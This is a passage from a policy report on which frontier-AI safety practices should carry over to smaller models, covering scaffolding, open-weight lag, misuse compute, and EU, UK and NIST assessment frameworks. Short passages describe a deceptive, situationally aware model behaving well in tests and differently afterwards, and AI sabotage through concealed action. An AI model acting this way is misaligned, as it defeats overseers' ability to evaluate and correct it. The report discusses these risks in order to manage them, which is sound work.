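Developers can also build software around a model, called scaffolding, that lets it search, run programs, keep notes or divide work among several copies of itself. Most scaffolded products, including customer-service agents and language-learning apps, do not make the model more dangerous, but some do. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and in 2024 it became the first system of its kind to find a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built elaborate scaffolding around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for cyber espionage.

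Scaffolding is cheap compared with training, and once someone publishes a good design, anyone can copy it. The developer of the underlying model can't test every design in advance. Governments and a few other organisations can also add assets that developers lack, such as classified lists of software flaws or unpublished data on pathogens. Goemans and colleagues think the gains from such assets could be significant but are very hard to estimate, because few people can test them.

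One objection is that the base model still limits what scaffolding and extra computation can achieve. Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that more people can reach dangerous results as widely available models improve, even if the best results still require the best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* supports this reply. It found that models that fit on a gaming graphics card trailed the frontier by no more than a year. If that is still true, scaffolding that needed a frontier model in 2024 can now work with a model on a home computer.

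### What small models could be used for

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) of RAND, a US research institute, estimated how far models have shrunk and whether small ones would be enough for common kinds of online harm. Puri defines small models as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

The first part uses results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Puri averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. To see how small a capable model could be at a given date, Puri took the models above a certain average score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average score of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in one year, probably 2024 to 2025, since Puri consulted sources in May 2025. The best model on the leaderboard scored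 52%, so models scoring 35% were not the strongest even then.

For the second part, Puri chose four real types of campaign:

- emails impersonating colleagues, like those that cost the technology company Ubiquiti more than $46 million in 2015
- a network of 13,000 fake accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets about the Brexit referendum
- fake nude images for blackmail, based on the 2019 app DeepNude
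- phone fraud with cloned voices

Puri divided each campaign into the texts, images and audio clips it would need and measured the computation for each kind of output on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2017. Puri then ran simulations that varied the number of messages, their length, the time available and the size of the model, and raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for missing steps, such as researching the victims. Ten V100 chips would still be enough for any of the campaigns, and a buyer could get them on eBay for a few thousand dollars.

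So little hardware is enough because generating the messages takes little computation. At the upper end of Puri's assumptions, the fake accounts post 100,000 messages of 100 tokens each, written by a 30-billion-parameter model. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes roughly 2 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 6 × 10^17 FLOP, about a millionth of the compute used to train Model A.

Puri acknowledges two main limits. Developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, in which case the scores overstate what the models can do. The simulations also assume that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough for the campaigns, which researchers haven't fully shown. Puri cites some evidence that they are. In one experiment, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones. In another, people identified fake faces made by a small image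 model only about 60% of the time, little better than guessing.

The study also provides little evidence about marginal risk. The Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit accounts predate modern language models, so people could evidently run such campaigns without them. In the email simulation, the attacker already controls company email accounts, and gaining that control may be the harder part. Small models make the writing cheaper and possibly more convincing, but Puri's figures don't show how much more harm would result.

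Governments could respond by restricting access to much smaller amounts of computing power, for example through export controls on chips. But Puri estimates that each of five legitimate uses needs more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. A limit low enough to stop any of the campaigns would therefore also block all five uses.

The published figures support a weaker version of this finding. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP, and training a recommendation system takes 10^18 to 10^19. But in Puri's table, a day of call-centre transcription takes 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP and screening a company's email takes 10^14 to 10^15. Even the smallest simulated set of fake accounts, with 50,000 posts of 50 tokens from a 2-billion-parameter model, needs more than either, at about 10^16. The legitimate and harmful uses overlap in the compute they need. That is enough to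 support Puri's conclusion, because any limit that stopped the harmful uses would also stop a lot of research and business.

### Specialist biology models

Some biology models could be dangerous without being general-purpose. They learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to predict the structures of molecules or design new ones. A model that can design useful molecules might also help someone design harmful ones.

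Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025 by the Arc Institute, a US research organisation, shows how the legal definitions apply to such models. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the formula from the previous section, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's upper threshold. Evo 2 generates DNA sequences, not language, images or video, so it probably isn't a general-purpose AI model under EU law either. As a precaution, its developers chose to leave viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data.

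Evo 2 also falls outside Anderljung and colleagues' 2023 definition of frontier AI, which excludes narrow models. They assumed that the builders of such models know what they are making, but the builders of a DNA model like Evo 2 can't know what each user will design with it.

Leaving narrow models to more targeted laws works only if such laws exist. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a targeted reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the order's general threshold. Evo 2 would have exceeded the biological threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois contain nothing similar.

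Governments can also intervene after someone has a harmful design, because, as Puri points out, that person still needs a laboratory to make it. Goemans and colleagues mention the US AI Action Plan, which requires federally funded researchers, but not other buyers, to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. Screening works the same way whether the design came from a specialist model, a chatbot or a person. Puri also warns that designing a biological weapon may be much easier than making a vaccine and getting it to a whole population. Relying on defences alone is therefore riskier in biology than in areas where people can repair the damage quickly.

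### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

How quickly a dangerous capability spreads depends largely on open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the latest measurement of their lag behind closed models, counting from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the open-weight model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

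The lag grows until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on November 4, when Moonshot released its parameters. Earlier leading open-weight models were mostly two to six months behind at launch. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores sooner with models they kept private, so open-weight models may be further behind the most capable models in existence.

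The lag also depends on the skill and the test. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in October 2026, was as capable at cybersecurity as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen, so public scores may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. The lag for a dangerous capability is therefore probably longer than the 93 days on the general index, and six months seems a better estimate for cybersecurity.

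Defenders can use the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread to other systems to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could write complete software exploits without human help. The company initially gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was also strong at this kind of work. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI has separately shown that GLM-5.3 can write working exploits.

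### Whether safeguards should stay once a capability is no longer frontier

Suppose a company releases its best model with checks on who can use it and filters against misuse. A year later, many other models have the same abilities. The company could keep the safeguards or treat the model as ordinary.

The first argument for dropping these standards is that the marginal risk is low, because restricting a model prevents little harm once anyone can download an equally capable one. Defenders also benefit from wide access. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

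Restrictions also have drawbacks. AISI points out that organisations can run open-weight models without sending data to the developer, and can rely on them not to change or disappear. Maldonado adds that a frontier category that is too broad is less focused on the dangerous models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies antitrust protection to cooperate on security if they release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

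A model's abilities may cause more harm after they leave the frontier, because many more people then have them. Existing defences can also be slow to reach the people who need them. Epoch AI gave the model GLM-5.3 some Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

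Under the marginal-risk argument, the least careful company would set the standard for all the others, because each company could drop its safeguards once another had released an equally capable model without them.

Much of this disagreement is about whether society has adapted, and the answer differs between dangers. A software flaw is of little use to attackers once nearly everyone has installed the fix, so safeguards against exploiting old flaws can reasonably lapse then. Biology has no equivalent of a software update that reaches most people within weeks, so safeguards there should last longer. In both cases, evidence about defences is a better reason to relax a safeguard than a model's age or ranking. The evidence should be stronger when the company plans to release the model's parameters, since it can't undo the release.

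## Choosing which practices to carry over

A system below every legal threshold can still have a dangerous capability, but its developer doesn't need to copy everything a frontier company does. Some frontier practices guard against dangers that only the strongest models pose, and others need more people than a small company employs. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues considered their four core standards appropriate for other foundation models, and suggested that only some additional practices might be specific to the frontier. Frontier practices have become more detailed since then, so anyone applying them to a weaker system now has to decide whether each one is worth adopting.

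### Four questions for sorting practices

Four questions settle most cases:

1. Does the hazard exist in the smaller system?
2. Does the cost shrink with the system, or does it stay fixed?
3. Can a developer do it without a frontier laboratory's staff?
4. Does it still work once other people can download or modify the model?

Developers should consider the hazard first, because even an easy practice is a waste if it guards against something the system can't do. Whether a hazard applies depends more on the system's abilities and connections than on its size. Model A, the invented 8-billion-parameter chat model, probably can't break into a company's network unaided, but it can give a patient wrong advice about a drug. Model B may have inherited dangerous abilities from the frontier model it was distilled from, so its developer should assume it has that model's hazards until tests show otherwise.

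Some practices cost less for smaller systems. Filtering training data, for example, costs less when there is less data. But hiring biologists to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon costs about the same for any model. If such a review costs $200,000, that is 0.2% of the cost of a $100 million training run but about 22% of the roughly $900,000 cost of Model B's own training. Small developers can sometimes avoid a fixed cost by sharing the work or using published results.

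The staffing question is partly about who knows the model well. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) points out that a developer's employees know best which techniques bring out their own model's abilities. A company that builds on someone else's model lacks that knowledge, even if its engineers are highly skilled.

A developer can't monitor, filter or withdraw copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so safety work done before release lasts longer. If the developer removes dangerous material from the training data, every copy of the model lacks it, although someone can add it back by fine-tuning.

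If the hazard is absent, the developer can leave the practice to frontier companies. If the hazard is present and the other answers are favourable, the practice carries over in full. If the practice costs too much or needs specialists, the developer should look for a lighter version that addresses the same hazard. If it would fail after download, the developer of an open-weight model has to find a substitute that works before release. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can skip the last question.

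### The UK government's nine practices

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) is a good list to choose from. Schuett and colleagues considered it the most comprehensive and detailed list at the time. Six of its nine practices cover areas in which leading companies had made voluntary commitments in July 2023.

The government described the list as a menu for "a very small number of AI organisations" and made none of it compulsory. It did not expect lower-risk organisations to consider so many measures. It gave responsible capability scaling as an example of a practice "not designed for lower capability or non-frontier AI systems". It accepted that some of the others might be relevant more widely, but did not specify which. The four questions give these results:

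| Practice | Below the frontier | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Keep for the frontier | It prepares a developer for new dangers in its own next models |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming | Lighter form | Some hazards remain, but specialist tests have fixed costs |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Lighter form | Users need the information, but governments rarely need a briefing |
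| Security controls, including for model weights | Lighter form | Customer data needs protection even when the parameters are public |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Whole | It is cheap and also helps with open-weight models |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Whole, for realistic images, audio and video | Small models can make convincing fakes |
| Research on risks posed by AI | Keep for the frontier | It needs research staff and access to the strongest models |
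| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Lighter form, for hosted systems | Developers can't see how people use downloaded copies |
| Data input controls and audits | Lighter form | The cost shrinks with the data, and the effect survives download |

Under responsible capability scaling, a company decides in advance which levels of risk would be unacceptable and which safeguards each level requires. It also prepares to pause if the safeguards aren't ready. This makes most sense for a company whose next model may do things that no earlier model could. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers with published policies, including some that don't make the leading models, such as Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. A mid-sized company can therefore write such a policy, but its models may never reach the policy's thresholds.

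One part of capability scaling, reassessing risk when a system changes, is useful to almost any developer. The UK government suggests a new risk assessment when a developer fine-tunes a model or connects it to tools, and ordinary products often go through such changes. A developer can also write down before testing which results would stop the release. This takes almost no effort and makes it harder to explain away a bad result later.

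A vulnerability reporting structure gives outsiders a clear way to tell the developer about problems such as jailbreaks, and gives the developer a process for dealing with them. A product with few users will probably receive few reports, so running the process takes less work for a smaller system. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, but it can warn users and fix the next version.

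Identifiers include watermarks, which are hidden patterns that software can detect in an image, recording or text. They carry over in full because the hazard does not depend on a frontier model, but they are an unreliable defence. People who download a model can often switch the watermark off, and the UK government called the field "highly nascent". For an AI medical note-taker, a label telling doctors that AI wrote the note is probably more useful than a watermark.

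The work involved in data controls depends on who made the data. The company that fine-tunes Model A on a billion tokens of medical text has 1/15,000 as much text to check as Model A's developer had. It should look for patients' names and wrong doses, and has little reason to commission an outside audit for weapons-related material. Model B's developer has an unusual advantage because the teacher model generated all 3 trillion tokens of Model B's training text, so the developer can choose not to request text on dangerous subjects.

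### Practices that the 2023 paper reserves for frontier models

Anderljung and colleagues give five examples of practices that frontier systems seem likely to need beyond the four core standards. Most have much less purpose for non-frontier systems, though the reasons differ.

The first is to avoid large jumps in capability between models. Anderljung and colleagues suggest limiting a new model's training compute to a multiple of the compute used for the largest model known to be safe, with an adjustment for better algorithms. In symbols:

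C_new × E ≤ k × C_safe

Here C_new and C_safe are the training compute of the new model and the safe model, E is how much more efficient the new algorithms are, and k is the largest jump allowed. They propose no value for k, but the change log in Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains a comparable figure. In October 2024, Anthropic decided to run a comprehensive assessment after each fourfold increase in efficiency-adjusted compute, or after six months of other improvements. If k is 4, the safe model used 10^25 FLOP, and algorithms have become twice as efficient, the new model may use up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

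Model A used 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is far below that limit. Its developer may be making a large jump from its own previous model, but other companies have already studied stronger models of the same kind. If those models were safe without special safeguards, the limit has little purpose for Model A. If they were safe only because their developers filtered requests and checked customers, a weaker model without those protections could still be dangerous. Compute is also a poor guide for Model B, which got its abilities from its teacher, and for a DNA model like Evo 2, which has few larger predecessors to compare it with.

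Frontier companies can also slow their releases. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026, that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A similar pause by Model A's developer would achieve much less, because its customers could switch to stronger models already available.

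Forecasting capabilities before training is another reserved practice. A developer can train several small versions of a planned model, measure how performance improves with compute, and extend the trend to the full size. If the forecast is worrying, the developer can test the model more often during training, delay training until certain safeguards are ready, or cancel it. Frontier companies find this forecasting difficult too. Anthropic at first wanted its tests to leave a safety margin for a sixfold scale-up, but reported in 2024 that it could not predict such margins with confidence using its techniques.

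A developer behind the frontier can usually forecast a model's performance more easily, by looking up how existing models of similar size and design perform. For Model B, the best starting point is its teacher's results on dangerous-capability tests. Full-scale forecasting is therefore unnecessary in most cases, but it is still worth checking published results before paying for a training run.

Anderljung and colleagues also want frontier developers to use the best available alignment methods, meaning training methods that make a model do what people intend. They are concerned that a deceptive and "situationally aware" model could recognise a test, behave well during it and act differently afterwards.

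Sabotage by an AI system requires fairly advanced abilities. Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals independently and conceal what they are doing. When the risk first becomes plausible, Anthropic accepts that the case for safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations". Model A's developer could likewise argue that the model can't carry out a long, hidden plan. The argument is weaker if a customer lets the model make payments or delete files, since ordinary mistakes could then cause serious damage. In that case, limiting the model's permissions would help more than advanced research on deception.

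The fourth practice is an internal audit function, a team that checks whether a company manages its risks properly and is independent of the managers it checks. Frontier companies have the resources for this kind of separation. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, anonymous channels for employees to report breaches, and a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. It also promises to share each unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees.

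A company of 15 people can't do this, and everyone in it may have worked on the product. It still needs someone to check that it keeps its safety promises, because a small company also has commercial reasons to release early. It could give one named person the authority to delay a release and keep a short record of each decision. An outsider could occasionally read the records to provide some of the independence that a small staff lacks.

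State-of-the-art security protects a frontier model's parameters from theft, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic described plans that included requiring several people to approve access to the parameters, planting fake parameters to expose intruders, and searching its premises for surveillance devices. Such measures cost about the same for a small model as for a large one.

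Protecting a model's parameters from theft brings much less benefit when the model is weaker. If equally capable models are free to download, a criminal gains little by stealing Model A, and if its developer publishes the parameters, there is nothing to steal. Anthropic made a similar judgement in October 2024, when it dropped a commitment to protect its lower-risk models against distillation by outsiders, explaining that those models had not reached potentially harmful capability thresholds. A smaller developer still needs ordinary security to protect its customers' data and prevent tampering with the model. Model B may need stronger security if tests show that it kept the teacher's dangerous abilities.

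### Broad principles or detailed rules

After choosing a practice, a regulator has to decide how specifically to describe it. The regulator can write a rule that requires or forbids a specific action, such as a ban on driving faster than 70 miles per hour, or a principle that sets an aim, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and leaves people to work out how to meet it.

For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, overseeing companies closely and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. Principles work better when the risks are poorly understood or nobody knows which action would reduce them. Detailed rules for capability tests, for example, could soon be obsolete. Rules work better when the right action is clear and companies have reasons to avoid it. Schuett and colleagues would therefore keep requirements for capability scaling and evaluations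 abstract but make reporting requirements quite specific, because governments already know roughly what information they need and companies may want to withhold it.

Schuett and colleagues base their recommendation on several assumptions, two of which are specific to frontier developers: that these companies are best placed to invent new safety practices, and that they can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. Neither is likely to be true of a ten-person company without a lawyer. If the law requires only "adequate" tests, such a company may spend far too much or do almost nothing. Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong.

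Rules are also more practical than principles when there are many developers. Judging whether a company has met a principle takes case-by-case work from skilled officials, which a regulator might manage for a dozen frontier companies but not for thousands of small ones. It is much easier to check compliance with a rule, such as a requirement to publish a contact address for vulnerability reports.

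Non-frontier systems vary widely, and a detailed rule that suits a chatbot may be pointless for a transcription tool. Rules can also be burdensome without being effective. Schuett and colleagues give the example of US nuclear regulators, who imposed specific requirements on power plants. These requirements did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and people considered them too burdensome. The regulators began moving towards principles in the 1990s.

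EU product law offers a useful compromise. Authorities presume that a company complies with the law if it follows certain official standards, which is known as a "presumption of conformity". A regulator could similarly set a principle for small AI developers and approve an optional checklist for meeting it. Most small companies would probably follow the checklist, but one with an unusual product could show that it met the principle in another way.

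The quality of the checklist would depend on who wrote it. Schuett and colleagues warn that standards bodies dominated by industry may care more about low compliance costs than about harm to the public. Large companies might also add steps that only they can afford. Anderljung and colleagues recognise that regulation can strengthen established companies, and they suggest subsidies and other support to limit smaller organisations' costs.

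### Tiered safety levels

A tiered scheme sets different measures for different levels of danger, so a developer of a weaker system has less to do. US laboratories have long used biosafety levels in this way. For each level, an official manual lists specific containment measures, down to where to put the handwashing sinks. A laboratory can follow these instructions without working out its own theory of infection.

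The four-tier release scheme that Anderljung and colleagues sketched extends well below the frontier. Their example for the lowest tier is a chatbot that can answer primary-school questions about biology and some secondary-school ones. Frontier regulation would add no restrictions on it, though other AI laws would still apply. The next tier is for models whose tests found no severe risk but left notable uncertainty, such as an assistant that can summarise large amounts of scientific literature but can't produce new insights. Its developer would monitor it carefully and restrict high-risk parties' access to its parameters. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the model could move to the lowest tier.

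This scheme works well for removing unnecessary restrictions, but it gives the developer of a lowest-tier model no positive duties. It would need a short list of basic measures for that tier, such as those in the table above that carry over in full. The year of monitoring is also of limited use for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall them.

Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels. According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company required level 2 standards for its models at the time and level 3 for models with more dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop weapons. In October 2024, it redefined the levels to describe sets of safeguards rather than models. This let it match safeguards to a particular capability instead of putting a whole model in one category.

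Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has since revised it several times. In version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, the levels describe only the safeguards on existing models. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future capabilities were "overly rigid". It now recommends that, for each capability threshold, frontier developers make a strong argument that their models will not cause catastrophic harm. It accepts that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument, and would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments.

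Critics think the new approach is too loose. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time and outsiders have to trust the company. A small developer would also be likely to have few outside readers who study its argument closely enough to find the mistakes.

Anthropic's reason for abandoning fixed lists applies mainly to abilities that no model has had yet. When a system is below the frontier, other developers have usually seen its abilities before and know something about which safeguards work. A fixed list therefore suits small developers' systems better than Anthropic's next model, as long as someone updates it when weaker systems gain new abilities.

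Small developers can still analyse the risks of similar models together, as Anthropic usually does under its current policy. Its risk reports cover all its publicly deployed models, including those that are no longer its best. Anthropic also recommends that the wider industry allow one analysis to cover a broad category of models, and that whoever decides which developers must provide an analysis try to spare smaller companies unnecessary work. A company that sells five similar versions of Model A could write one risk analysis for all of them and add a page on each version's differences.

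## Risk assessment and capability testing for smaller models

A developer that writes one risk analysis for several similar models must still decide what to include. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes a full frontier assessment step by step. Independent experts, including Markus Anderljung and Yoshua Bengio, drafted it.

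The chapter covers only systemic-risk models, and signing the Code is voluntary even for their providers. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute. The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Some signatories make mainly smaller models, and the chapter does not apply to those with no systemic-risk model. Applying it to Model A therefore extends it by analogy. If its teacher's computation takes Model B past 10^25 FLOP, however, its provider has the EU's full duties and can use the Code to meet them.

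### A full frontier assessment

The provider starts by identifying risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Four risks must always be on its list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
- loss of human control over the model

For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could come about.

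The provider then analyses the risks. Staff gather information that doesn't depend on the model, such as past incidents and the abilities of competing products. They test the model with question sets, practical tasks and attacks on its safeguards. They may also run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Some of the testing has to be open-ended, to find abilities that nobody thought to look for. The provider uses this evidence to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, in numbers or in words such as "moderate".

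Next, the provider decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must first define measurable risk levels based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something and users may get around the safeguards.

If a risk is unacceptable, the provider holds back or restricts the model, adds safeguards and starts again from the identification step. The provider must complete the process before release and repeat it when there is good reason to think the earlier conclusion no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or when the model gets new tools.

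### What testing costs

Few prices for such assessments are published, but the Code gives an idea of the people and time involved. Suitable qualifications for an evaluator include a relevant doctorate or three years of relevant work. At least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and test methods.

If two specialists spend 20 days on each of the four mandatory risks, at an assumed $1,000 per person per day, the staff cost is $160,000. At the chip price assumed earlier for Model B, training Model A costs about $1.2 million, so the assessment would add about 13%. The company that fine-tunes Model A on medical text spends about $80 on computing, so the same assessment would cost about 2,000 times as much as the training.

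Automated tests are far cheaper. If Model A writes a 1,000-token answer to each of 2,000 questions, it uses 2 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^6) = 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP. One H100 chip would take about a minute to do this at the speed the Commission assumes for training. Chips are less efficient when generating text, but even at a fiftieth of that speed the test would take about an hour and cost $3.

Testing a small model can require little equipment. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on more than 1,000 items each, using laptops for most of the work on two of them. Tests in which a model carries out a long task cost more, up to about $85 a run in AISI's simulated network attacks. A small developer saves mostly by needing less of specialists' time.

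### A lighter version

The Code often requires state-of-the-art methods, but it allows simpler ones that can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. Ruling one out this way should be easier for Model A than for a frontier model.

The Code also provides for "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests, between full assessments. These don't have to meet its standards for rigour, staffing or elicitation (drawing out everything a model can do). The provider runs them at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in advance. These can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, wider user access, more computation at the time of use, or a new tool. Depending on the results, the provider broadens its testing or repeats the full assessment.

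These inexpensive tests supplement a full assessment for systemic-risk models, but a small developer would use them in place of a full assessment unless a result gave it reason to do more. This provides less assurance than following the Code, so it makes sense only where other evidence, such as research on similar models, already indicates that severe harm is unlikely.

| Step | Full assessment | Lighter version |
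|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Structured search and scenarios, including the four mandatory risks | A page on what could go wrong with the product, with a few lines on each of the four |
| Analyse them | State-of-the-art tests by specialists, risk modelling and estimates | Published results for similar models, automated tests and a trial of the finished product |
| Decide | Measurable risk levels with a safety margin | Pass marks written down before testing, also with a margin |
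| Mitigate and reassess | Add safeguards and repeat the process | Fix the problem and rerun the affected tests |

The lighter version also leaves out the outside evaluators that the Code normally requires. A developer can start the document from a public-domain template by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The template, which is based on the Code, includes sections on identifying, analysing and accepting risks.

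Ordinary hazards deserve most of the attention in many products. For the medical company, the most useful test is probably to run the model on a few hundred invented consultations and have a clinician check the resulting notes for wrong doses and missing allergies.

### Measuring marginal risk

Whether a test result matters depends partly on what people can already do without the model. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft that the US standards agency NIST does not appear to have finalised, deals only with marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do. The draft covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that can perform dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Model A is too small, and Model B is covered only if it meets the condition on dangerous tasks.

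For a single scenario, marginal risk can be written as:

ΔR = P₁ × H₁ − P₀ × H₀

P₁ is the probability of the harm once the model is available, and H₁ is the size of that harm. P₀ and H₀ are the same quantities when people have only existing tools. A model can raise the probability by making an attack cheaper or feasible for more people, and it can increase the harm by making an attack work on a larger scale. Physical obstacles, such as the need for a laboratory, can keep the difference between the two cases small even if the model gives good advice.

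Researchers can't directly measure the probabilities of rare disasters, so they use uplift studies on safe tasks that need similar skills. If the control group has only a search engine, the study measures the effect of having any AI at all. For a model below the frontier, the control group should also have the best freely available models.

An uplift study needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%. Few small developers could afford a study that large. NIST suggests that organisations with limited resources compare their model with a "proxy model", a widely used one whose risks are better understood. If a laboratory study has found that the proxy gives only limited help, and the new model scores much lower on related questions, the developer can infer that its own model helps even less.

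A small model adds almost no misuse risk if people can already get another model that is at least as good at every step of the harmful task, as cheap to run, as easy to modify and no better protected against misuse. A model with a higher general score may not meet all these conditions. For example, Kimi K3 is far more capable than Model A but far too large to run on a laptop, so Model A could still help someone who wants to work privately on a laptop. But people can already download many models of about Model A's size, so Model A would probably add little risk.

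This argument applies only to misuse. If a medical note-taker writes down the wrong dose, the harm to the patient is the same whether or not other note-takers make the same mistake.

### Why many small additions can matter

Comparing each new model with what is already available can hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose 20 developers release models one after another, and each model raises a novice's chance of success by half a percentage point over the previous best. Each developer can honestly report a negligible marginal risk, but together they have raised the chance by 10 points. A developer can reveal the increase by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as the best models available on a particular date.

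The number of models can matter even if none is more capable than the others. Suppose there are 50 models and each has a 5% chance of having badly broken safeguards. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one model has badly broken safeguards is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, and an attacker needs only one. Real models often share a base model, so their flaws are not independent. Once one unprotected model is freely available, additional models of the same ability add little risk.

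A small developer can't measure the combined effect of everyone's releases. A government institute that tests many models is better placed to do so.

### Screening Model A

Model A's developer chooses an open-weight model of similar size for comparison, one that researchers have studied without finding serious uplift. Before testing, the developer decides that a score clearly above the comparison model's will trigger deeper tests. It then gives both models 400 multiple-choice questions about biology laboratory work and 50 short cybersecurity tasks. It also gives Model A 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would do well on the harmful requests but be useless.

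Easy tests can be more informative for Model A than for a frontier model. NIST warns that in chemistry and biology, tasks simpler than real misuse often have limited value because the best models already match human experts on them. A weaker model may still fail such tasks, and failing an easy step is good evidence that it would also fail the whole task.

Suppose Model A gets 41% of the biology questions right and the comparison model gets 40%. With 400 questions, a one-point gap could easily be due to chance, so the developer does no further biology testing. In cybersecurity, Model A solves 15 of the 50 tasks and the comparison model solves 6. Two equally able models would produce a gap that large only a few per cent of the time. The developer therefore tests Model A's cybersecurity capabilities further, in line with NIST's advice to follow tests that need few resources with more intensive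 and precise ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a risk.

The developer first checks whether Model A saw the tasks during training by testing it on 50 new ones. If it now solves only 7, it had probably memorised published solutions. If it solves 14, the ability is probably real, and the developer hires a security specialist for a few weeks. The specialist connects the model to common security tools, gives it more attempts and reads the records of what it did. If Model A can do something dangerous that comparable free models can't, the developer fully assesses that risk before release. The biology result gives no reason to pay for the same work on biology risks.

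### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

The Code also lets a provider do less if its model closely resembles one that is already considered safe. The provider applies this rule separately to each risk. An existing model can serve as a safe reference model if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication on July 10, 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
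- The provider has sufficient insight into its architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards and similar characteristics. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models, and for models on which it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the parameters.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model is "similarly safe or safer" if it also meets three conditions:

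- The provider foresees no materially different scenario in which the risk leads to harm.
- On all relevant state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- There are no known differences, including in safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

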